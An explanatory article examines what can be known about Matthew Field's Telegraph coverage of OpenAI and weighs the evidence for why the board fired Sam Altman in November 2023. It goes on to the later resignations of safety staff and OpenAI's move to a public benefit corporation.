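# Matthew Field's Telegraph reporting on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the 2023 board crisis

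## Matthew Field, the Telegraph and OpenAI

Matthew Field is a technology reporter at The Daily Telegraph, a national newspaper in London. He covers OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and on 22 November it took him back. The crisis put OpenAI's odd corporate structure on the front pages. It also left reporters with a lasting problem, because the people who knew why the board had acted said little in public, and most of those who did talk had a stake in the outcome.

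It is hard to judge how Field handled that problem. The Telegraph keeps most of its journalism behind a subscription, and no story on OpenAI under his byline appears to be available in an open or syndicated copy, or even to have a headline and date on record elsewhere. Even subscribers can't tell from a shared byline which reporter got which fact, and another newsroom may have cut paragraphs from a syndicated copy or changed its headline. Neither the Telegraph's general line on technology nor the work of Field's colleagues is a substitute for his own articles.

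### Career and beat

Field was a freelance technology journalist until the Telegraph hired him in 2018 for Technology Intelligence, a new reporting team of twelve. Tobitt's article for the trade site Press Gazette, *Telegraph announces six new hires for technology team*, lists three new reporters from outside the paper: Field, Natasha Bernal of The Lawyer and Joseph Archer of the Sun. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published what looks like the Telegraph's own text, almost unaltered.

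Neither version is dated, but other reports suggest a Thursday between April and August 2018. BusinessCloud's *The Telegraph launches Technology Intelligence venture* (2018) appeared on 19 March, and Tobitt says the launch happened "in March", so the hiring news probably came in April or later. The hiring news also presents James Titcomb's promotion to Silicon Valley bureau chief as new. Roush (2021), in *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor* ("Telegram" is a slip for Telegraph), dates his time in that job from August 2018. Talking Biz News adds that the announcement came on a Thursday.

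AI was not officially Field's subject at first. Roxhill Media, which runs a database of journalists, published notes from an event with the team's editors. They list Field as "US Tech Intelligence Reporter, covering consumer tech" and Archer as covering AI and robotics. The notes are undated, but they place Titcomb still in Silicon Valley, so they date from before the summer of 2021, well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The "US" in Field's title may be a mistake, because the same list gets Bernal's surname wrong and the 2018 announcement did not include Field among the reporters moving to San Francisco.

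Hayden Field also covered Altman's dismissal, so it is easy to confuse her with Matthew Field when searching for "Field" and "OpenAI". SABEW's *Hayden Field*, a speaker profile from an American association of business journalists, describes her as senior AI reporter at The Verge and previously AI reporter at CNBC.

### OpenAI in autumn 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, and to do it for the benefit of humanity. But training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to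 the charity.

The charity kept control of this capped-profit company. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reproduces the board's announcement of 17 November, in which the directors called the charity "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". They also identified it as a 501(c)(3), a legal status named after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities.

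*OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American, describes the non-profit as "fully" owning the commercial company. That is not quite right, because investors and employees held financial stakes in the company, while the non-profit had the right to run it. Microsoft, the main investor, had put in $10 billion in January 2023, according to Scientific American. This gave it a claim on profits but no seat on the board, and so no vote on who should be chief executive.

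The non-profit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a robotics engineer. The forum post linked Toner and McCauley with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Their affiliation was easy to document, but it is much harder to establish whether it explains how they voted, a question early commentary often skipped.

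Sutskever and the three outside directors formed a majority of the six-member board. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, and a founder with a large block of voting shares can often defeat a hostile board. A charity has no shareholders, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. They could also remove the chief executive by majority vote, without asking Microsoft. The board had started 2023 with nine members, but three left during the year. On a board of nine, the same four directors would have been in the minority.

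Accounts of the crisis often mention that Altman held no equity in OpenAI, apart from a small indirect interest through an investment fund. Shares in the commercial company, however many, would not have protected him, because they carried no vote on the charity's board. His lack of equity mattered for trust, because OpenAI could present its chief executive as someone with little to gain personally from putting profit ahead of the mission.

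All of this describes formal power. In *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests*, a New Statesman commentary from the day of Altman's return, Dunn (2023) argued that the episode had shown who was "really in control". Judging by the title, Dunn almost certainly did not mean the directors, whom the article describes as "driven by a moral rather than a financial code". The argument has considerable merit, because the board could dismiss a chief executive but could not make the staff stay or make Microsoft go on supplying money and computing power. Still, one defeat in one week is weak evidence that the charity had never had real control, since the same directors had just removed Altman. OpenAI has since replaced the arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

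### What each kind of source can establish

A structure like this leaves the important decisions to a few people, and reporters have to rely on what is announced or leaked. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023), a blog round-up by a software developer, gives a good idea of what was available in the first days. It includes the company's statement, an internal memo seen by the news site Axios, and claims from unnamed sources reported by the journalist Kara Swisher.

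The company statement is the best evidence of what the board decided and of the reason it was willing to give. It gives the date, the interim successor (Mira Murati, the chief technology officer) and the charge that Altman was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It contains no example of this lack of candour, so a reporter could safely write that the board had made the accusation, but not yet that it was true.

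Public posts have the same strength and weakness, except that they reflect one person's interests instead of a company's. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported for the Associated Press on Brockman's reaction. Brockman had just lost the chair of the board and was not a neutral witness, but his post is solid evidence of which side he took and how early. The headline, as Fortune ran it, quotes him as saying "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did". "Going rogue" is a much stronger charge, and it appears outside the quotation marks. This is framing, the choice of which facts, causes and voices a news report puts first. It often happens after the reporter has filed, because editors write most headlines, so a Telegraph headline above Field's name may not reflect his judgement.

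A leaked memo shows what managers told their staff, which is often franker than what they tell the press. But executives who write to hundreds of people during a crisis must expect a leak.

Anonymous insiders are the hardest sources to assess, but they have been nearly indispensable to reporting on OpenAI. Often nobody else who was in the meeting will talk, and an employee who does can lose a job or valuable shares. But readers cannot tell what the source wants or how close the source was to the events. Two newspapers that each cite "a person familiar with the matter" may have spoken to the same person. An account is easier to assess when the reporter gives the source's position, such as whether the source is a director or a director's friend, and easier still when documents or sworn testimony later support it.

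Named interviews remove some of these doubts, but they usually come later. In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, a podcast interview about Farrow's New Yorker profile of Altman, the host says Farrow senses that people have become much more willing to talk about Altman's honesty, some of them on the record. When sources are named, readers can consider who is speaking and why. But people who speak years afterwards know how the story turned out, and some of them will have joined a competitor by then.

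Court papers are stronger on this point because they can include what people wrote before the controversy began. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, reproduced an email from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against Altman and the company. Altman sent the email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. He wanted to release, soon, a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and gave as one reason that "this helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". The email shows that Altman told the board about this plan, promised to discuss it further at the next meeting, and was open about wanting to make things harder for competitors. It does not show how the directors replied or whether anything came of the plan, and OpenAI released no open language model of that kind until August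 2025. Lawyers also choose exhibits to win cases, so the emails that become public are not a fair sample of those people sent.

Government records are most useful for checking company statements, though some claims are much easier to check than others. When OpenAI announced a partnership with the British government, it said that its London office, opened in 2023, had grown to more than 100 staff. A reporter can compare a figure like that with the accounts that British companies must file on a public register. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A reporter can use the signed agreement to confirm that both sides stated this intention, but would need later records, if the government publishes them, to check whether anyone shared any information.

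The remaining sources are other news outlets, whose second-hand reports rest on another outlet's reporting and can omit important details. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that the Trump administration would now let American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic share new models with the AI Security Institute before release, reversing an earlier request that they not do so. The article's opening paragraphs credit "the newspaper" without naming a Telegraph reporter or indicating whether the story came from a minister, an official or a document. They are good evidence that the Telegraph published the claim, but they add no evidence that it is true. Even if twenty other outlets had repeated the story in the same way, there would still be only one source. The Straits Times version also doesn't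 show whether Field or a colleague wrote the original story.

### News reports and opinion

British newspapers separate reporting from opinion on the page more strictly than their reputations suggest. A news report carries a reporter's name and should be judged on its facts. A leading article is unsigned and gives the newspaper's opinion, while columnists sign their work and give their own. So a Telegraph leader on AI regulation is evidence of the paper's politics, but not of what Field thinks or how he chose his facts.

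Orlowski (2023), a business columnist at the Telegraph, published a comment on the board crisis in UnHerd, an opinion website, on 21 November. Orlowski argued that higher interest rates had made investors warier of risky bets and had upset the models that value fast-growing companies on profits far in the future. Earlier enthusiasms such as cryptocurrencies had already collapsed, so venture capitalists "badly need AI to be a hit". Orlowski took Altman's "instantaneous resurrection" as a sign that investors still believed in the star chief executive and preferred not to look too closely at what they were buying. OpenAI had not yet taken Altman back on the morning of 21 November, so the phrase presumably refers to the job that Microsoft had offered him the day before. The interpretation is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to count it as the Telegraph's reporting, let alone Field's.

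The team that hired Field was launched with a campaigning purpose, which complicates the tidy division. In Press Gazette's *The Telegraph aims to become UK’s leading publisher of technology journalism*, Allister Heath, the Sunday Telegraph editor who led the project, promised that the team would be at the forefront of campaigning on technology, "pressing for policies that unleash an entrepreneurial revolution". According to the launch announcement in InPublishing, a magazine for the publishing trade, the team would also seek answers and campaign "to remove whatever obstacles it finds". Its original list of subjects included AI.

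This is weak evidence of a friendly attitude to OpenAI. The editors' other stated interest, according to the Roxhill notes, was why British start-ups sell themselves to larger American companies. A reporter on such a team might see OpenAI's London office as welcome investment in Britain, or as another large American company hiring away the engineers that British start-ups need.

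## The November 2023 firing: first reports and later testimony

OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023 at about 12:30 p.m. in San Francisco, or 8:30 p.m. in London. British reporters had to cover it late in the day, when nearly everyone with knowledge of the firing was eight hours behind them. Field's articles from that week are not publicly available, so it is unknown which sources he had or which explanation of the firing he favoured, if any. The two explanations circulating at the time are much better documented, and later evidence supports one more than the other.

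### From 17 to 22 November

Altman learned on a video call around noon on the Friday that he had been fired. According to Axios, Microsoft's executives heard about a minute before the public did. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) was on Fortune's site within about 15 minutes, and the only reason it gave was the board's charge that Altman "was not consistently candid". Robison called OpenAI a "$29 billion startup", a valuation from earlier in the year. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they had a lot to lose if it collapsed.

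In the same announcement, the directors removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. The announcement gave little detail. Tsai wrote that day that it "sounds like there's something really bad" and could not tell whether Brockman was involved in it or had simply disagreed with the other four directors.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not fired Altman over "malfeasance" or the company's safety practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Axios obtained the memo the same day. Investors were pressing for Altman's return, and The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but had then missed a deadline to do so.

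Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, the interim chief executive, was by then trying to rehire both men. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch. Nadella responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

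On Monday, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to leave unless the board resigned, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman three days earlier and now apologised for it.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday in London, so some accounts date Altman's return to 21 November and others to 22 November. Altman came back as chief executive but not as a director, and he agreed to an internal investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat.

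### The safety explanation

Many people concluded that weekend that the directors had fired Altman because he was moving too fast. The best reporting behind this idea came from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who described long-running divisions at OpenAI and obtained a 2019 email in which Altman called the factions "tribes". Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought their article "strongly supports the theory" that the crisis grew out of disagreement between those who wanted to sell products quickly and those who wanted to be more careful. The Atlantic's article is good evidence that this disagreement existed but weaker evidence that it caused the vote, because a company can argue about safety for years without firing anyone over it.

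Other writers went further and blamed effective altruism (EA). By Monday, Roberts (2023) had collected examples in a Fortune newsletter about cryptocurrency. The writer James Ball had published a critique of OpenAI's management structure with the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was guessing like everyone else when he posted that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

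*OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, by Vinod Khosla, referred without qualification to the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Khosla was the first venture investor in OpenAI and stood to lose money from the firing, as the article states. In Britain, the harshest version of this criticism came from the Telegraph columnist Orlowski. In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023), published in Spiked, he asked readers to imagine "a cross between QAnon, the conspiracy cult, and Mensa".

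OpenAI and The Daily Beast both made claims that were too sweeping about the directors' links with effective altruism. An OpenAI spokesman had told the technology site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists", but McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity at the centre of the movement. The Daily Beast called the spokesman's claim "quickly debunked" and reported "tacit and explicit links" for all the remaining directors. However, neither D'Angelo nor Sutskever held a position comparable to McCauley's, and worrying about dangerous AI does not make someone an effective altruist.

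The vote count is a bigger problem for this account. Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes, so they needed Sutskever and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only director from the old board whom Altman's side accepted on the new one, which would be odd if he had just taken part in an ideological coup. The New Statesman (2023) described the four as "independents", but Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and worked with Altman every day.

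Altman's camp also had reasons to like the effective altruism story. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker (the reading app Readwise hosts a copy) that Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, with lawyers next to his bedroom and the crisis-communications manager Chris Lehane joining by phone and video. Lehane has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated the firing. Farrow and Marantz also report that Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb and a friend of Altman, sent a journalist negative information about the board. This doesn't make the story false, and plenty of people came to believe it on their own. But a reporter who heard it from "a person close to the talks" that weekend may well have been talking to someone working for Altman's return.

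Effective altruism's reputation seems to have been part of a dispute about who should sit on the board, which is different from directors voting according to the movement's doctrine. According to The Wall Street Journal, Sutskever was in a Slack channel where OpenAI executives, while discussing Toner, talked about getting rid of the company's associations with the movement. Effective altruism had become an embarrassment after the conviction of its most famous supporter, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried.

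On the day Altman returned, Reuters published a second version of the safety story. Its unnamed sources said that researchers had written to the board before the firing about a possible breakthrough in Q*, a project on mathematical reasoning. The Verge soon cited an unnamed source who said the board never received such a letter. Nothing made public since gives Q* an important role in the firing.

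### The candour explanation

The other explanation, which the board itself had given, was that the directors no longer believed what Altman told them. Lightcap's memo partly supported this. He had spoken to the directors, and he ruled out safety as the cause. But he was also one of the executives pushing for a new board by Sunday, and his phrase "a breakdown in communication" is much gentler than an accusation of dishonesty. Shear wrote on taking the job that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. His denial may be stronger evidence than Lightcap's, because the board had just hired him and he owed Altman nothing.

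By 21 November, Axios had described growing distrust of Altman among the directors, and the New York Times had reported a quarrel over an academic paper that Toner had co-written. Altman considered the paper too critical of OpenAI and too favourable to its rival Anthropic, and had wanted Toner off the board. He partly conceded the point in March 2024, saying he should have handled a dispute with a former director with more grace and care.

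The Washington Post added in December that senior employees had complained to the board of psychologically abusive behaviour by Altman. By then Toner had posted a short public statement. According to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, she said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". She also denied in the post that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. It was the clearest statement any director had made, but it came a week after the crisis ended and contained no example.

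### Toner's interview and the WilmerHale review

Toner gave examples in May 2024, in an interview with a TED podcast. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) led with her statement that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She accused Altman of "outright lying to the board" in some cases and of withholding information in others.

Taylor and Summers answered the ChatGPT complaint in The Economist, writing that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that its underlying model had been available for more than eight months. Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected a sensation, so this is a decent defence of not expecting one, but it doesn't address the complaint that a charity's directors learned of a public launch from social media.

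Toner's next example is more serious. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. Gwern's collection of links on the affair includes a 2024 report that OpenAI had removed Altman's ownership. Both sides can be right, since Altman may have made no money from the fund and still have failed to tell the directors something they needed to know to judge his independence.

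She also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said two executives had described "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots of him lying and manipulating people. Taylor replied in general terms that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return and that an outside review had already examined the firing. Toner explained the staff letter by saying that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The share sale is a simpler reason for at least some of the signatures. Either way, the letter shows that staff wanted Altman back, though most of them had not seen the information the board had.

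WilmerHale, an American law firm, conducted the outside review. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

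This finding vindicated Altman on whether he should keep his job, and it is often described as a vindication. But it supports the directors on why they fired him, since they had said from the first day that they did not trust him. The public has only the summary. Farrow and Marantz found that WilmerHale produced no written report, which surprised many employees. Altman told them that new directors had received oral briefings on the findings, but a person involved disputed this. Without a report, outsiders cannot check which of Toner's examples the lawyers examined or whether they believed them.

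### Sutskever's memo and deposition

In the first week, reporters knew that Sutskever had played a leading part in the firing, but not that he had written down the evidence against Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders for a 2025 book. Hagey described Sutskever and Murati collecting evidence against Altman. In one case, Altman told Murati that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

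If Hagey's account is right, the two explanations are hard to separate. Altman allegedly made a false statement, which is a matter of candour, but the statement was about a safety check. The directors' job was to keep the technology safe, so they had particular reason to care. They could truthfully deny that they had fired Altman to slow OpenAI down and still have been thinking about safety when they decided they couldn't rely on him.

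Sutskever confirmed the memo under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He testified that the independent directors asked him for it, and that he didn't show it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the problems disappear. At the start of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

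Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots had come from Murati and that he had accepted some of her accounts without asking the other people involved. He said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. He also thought the board had rushed the process because its members lacked experience. When The New York Times reported in 2024 that Murati had raised questions about Altman with the board, she replied that directors had approached her, that Altman already knew everything she told them, and that she had never supported the firing.

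Reports disagree about the length of Sutskever's material. According to the deposition, his memo about Altman was 52 pages long. The New Yorker reported about 70 pages. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker article, says this figure covers "Slack messages, H.R. documents, and explanatory text" across more than one memo. Sutskever testified that he had also written a critical memo about Brockman, which would account for the difference, though nobody seems to have published its length. By either count, much of the material is other people's messages rather than Sutskever's own argument.

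The New Yorker article added that Sutskever had told another director he did not think Altman should be the one with "his finger on the button". Farrow and Marantz also reported that, during Murati's single weekend as interim leader, Altman told her his team was doing opposition research on her and others responsible for his removal. Altman told the reporters he did not remember saying so.

The story became blunter as it spread. The New Yorker asked in its headline whether Altman could be trusted. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, joked that the answer to a question in a headline is almost always no. In Italy, Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) said the investigation described Altman as a "bugiardo cronico", a chronic liar, which fairly summarises what several of his former colleagues believe. The Italian headline, which means that not even the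 people who work with Altman trust him, goes further and is hard to reconcile with the staff letter of 2023.

### What a reporter could have known that week

On 22 November 2023, a careful reporter had enough evidence to suggest, cautiously, that the board fired Altman for a lack of candour. The board had accused him of misleading it, the chief operating officer and the new chief executive had each denied that safety was the cause, and newspapers had reported his quarrel with Toner. The reporter could also have written that OpenAI was divided over safety and that two directors had links with effective altruism, but the evidence available then did not support presenting those links as the reason for the firing.

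No outsider could have known about the memo, or that the interim chief executive had supplied much of it. The board bears much of the blame for this. It withheld its examples, perhaps on legal advice or to protect the executives who had complained, and so let people who wanted Altman back explain the firing. Journalists and Toner's interview later supplied much of the missing information, well before anyone testified. The sworn testimony mattered most for what it revealed about Sutskever's own part: who asked for the memo, why he hid it from Altman and how little of it he had checked.

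Later testimony supported some of that week's anonymous reporting. On 21 November Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about running OpenAI and merging the two companies. Two years later Sutskever testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend of the firing.

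## Safety resignations and restructuring: public statements and legal filings

The argument inside OpenAI about safety continued after Altman's return. Over the next year, many of the people who worked on safety left, and some explained why in public. The company also began replacing the legal structure that had let a charity's directors fire its chief executive. Field's articles on both subjects are not publicly available, so his sources are unknown. The original statements are mostly public, and they differ considerably from one another.

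### Sutskever, Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024, and their public statements were very different in tone.

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's exit on 14 May and published Altman's message to staff, which called him "a guiding light of our field". Sutskever posted that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was safe and beneficial, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. Reporters that day had no statement from him to support a claim that he had quit over safety. But his post is weak evidence that he was satisfied with OpenAI. Six months earlier he had given directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying, and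 in June he started a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason not to criticise it.

Leike was much blunter. In posts on 17 May, which Fortune (2024) reported the same day, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities until they reached "a breaking point". He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Other people can check that complaint more easily than his broader criticism of OpenAI's safety culture, which is largely a matter of judgement.

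OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Five people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that Leike's account was right and that the shortage of computing power had worsened after the board crisis. They were anonymous and may have shared Leike's grievances, and it is hard to say after ten months that a company has broken a four-year promise. Still, this is the best evidence to come out of the May resignations, because it concerns a specific commitment and doesn't depend on Leike alone.

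OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Altman conceded Leike's point that the company had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then published a longer reply, saying they had helped alert the world to the risks of AGI and that nobody had a proven playbook for building it. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) fairly describes the mood. The reassurances did not cover how much computing power the team had received.

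### Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, had left a month earlier, saying he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement so that he would be free to say so. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that refusing meant giving up money equal to at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He still could not say everything, because he had signed confidentiality terms when he joined.

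Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Employees received part of their pay as equity, which they earned over several years, and OpenAI told them they could lose the equity they had already earned if they refused to sign. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

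Altman replied within a day or so. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that the clause should not have been in any document. According to The Decoder, he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and said he had not known about the clause. Vox then published corporate documents with Altman's signature that gave the company the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

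The dispute affects how the resignations can be used as evidence. Before late May 2024, a former employee who said nothing might have been content or might have been protecting their savings, so reporters could not treat the quiet departures as a sign that most people who left had no complaint. Kokotajlo expected to lose a lot of money by making his own statement, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about OpenAI.

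### Murati and the later departures

Murati, by then back in her job as chief technology officer, resigned on 25 September 2024. She gave no safety reason, saying she wanted time and space "to do my own exploration" (O'Brien, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, 2024). The chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice-president of research, Barret Zoph, left on the same day. The departures looked coordinated, but Altman said that the three had decided independently and amicably (Axios, *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*, 2024). Murati started her own AI company the following year, with Zoph among its founders.

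John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He made a point of saying that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research. His departure is therefore harder to classify as a safety resignation, although Fortune (2024) later named him in the same sentence as Sutskever and Leike.

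Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI broke up his team. Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, but he left mainly because he wanted the freedom to publish and to work independently. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced his exit in January 2025 and wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". His complaint, which Fortune (2025) quoted, was about the race between companies, not that OpenAI was worse than its competitors. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be careful would have to speed up if others cut corners.

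Among the best-known people who left OpenAI, Leike and Kokotajlo said directly that they had lost confidence in how it handled safety. Brundage and Adler were worried about the whole industry, while Sutskever, Schulman and Murati gave other reasons for leaving.

### Whether resignations show that a company is less safe

An article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argued that the best explanation for the May departures, "it would seem", was that OpenAI was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously".

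The resignations alone do not establish that OpenAI neglected safety. They are evidence of neglect only to the extent that researchers are more likely to resign from a neglectful company than from a careful one, and in 2024 AI researchers had plenty of other reasons to move. Competitors were offering enormous pay, and investors were eager to fund almost anyone senior from OpenAI. Some of the departures in May could also have been a delayed result of the board crisis, since Sutskever had tried and failed to remove Altman.

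Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that the group working on AGI safety had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. He couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. By October, Fortune was writing that it "had become clear" that around half of the safety staff had left, a more confident claim than one former employee's estimate. The number of departures would be more informative if anyone had good comparison figures for OpenAI's other research teams over the same months, and for safety researchers at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It shows little if the safety staff left at the same rate as everyone else.

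"Less safe" is also ambiguous. The Superalignment team worked on future systems, so OpenAI could have denied it resources and still tested its current chatbots properly. A company can also become less safe because someone leaves, whatever the reason. According to Fortune, Murati often had to settle arguments between the more cautious researchers and the commercial team. If nobody took over that role, her exit weakened a check on the company, even if she did leave only to explore.

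The most useful further evidence would show how many days testers had before each launch, whether a bad result ever delayed one, what outside testers found, and whether the safety teams got the resources they had been promised. Some of this reached the press. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that people inside the company had complained that one launch came too soon. Such complaints are more direct evidence about the company's decisions than a resignation is, but they don't show that the product was dangerous.

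The same standard applies to anything Field wrote. A reporter could accurately say that Leike resigned over safety, based on his posts alone, but needed the evidence about computing power, or similar evidence, to say that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Listing Murati among the safety resignations would have attributed to her a motive she hadn't claimed.

### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

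People who resign can embarrass a company but can't stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI's non-profit board formally had the power to stop a release, and by late 2024 the company was planning to remove that power.

The pressure to restructure came from investors, whose returns OpenAI still capped. According to an account published by the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary form without the caps. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) gives the deadline for converting as two years. A later round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required OpenAI to finish by the end of 2025.

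OpenAI published its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. The commercial company would become a public benefit corporation, and the charity would hold shares in it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The charity would have given up control in exchange for great wealth and spent its income on causes such as health care, education and science. Its directors could no longer have fired Sam Altman, as they did in November 2023.

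Former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and in both states the attorney general is responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the charity would stay in control. Fortune (2025) noted that this would make OpenAI different from other AI companies organised as public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic. But OpenAI did not restore the limit on investors' returns.

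The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Microsoft also kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

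The foundation owns only 26 per cent of the company but controls it through special rights to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety and security committee, which OpenAI first set up eleven days after Leike's posts, can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* published the company's new charter and reported that it includes some of these protections.

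Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the first plan, acknowledged "substantial improvements" but pointed out that the attorneys general had required most of them, so OpenAI risks legal action if it weakens them. The weak point is that nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board at the start, so the directors who are supposed to overrule the company would mostly be overruling themselves. Even a bolder board could meet the same resistance from staff and Microsoft as in 2023.

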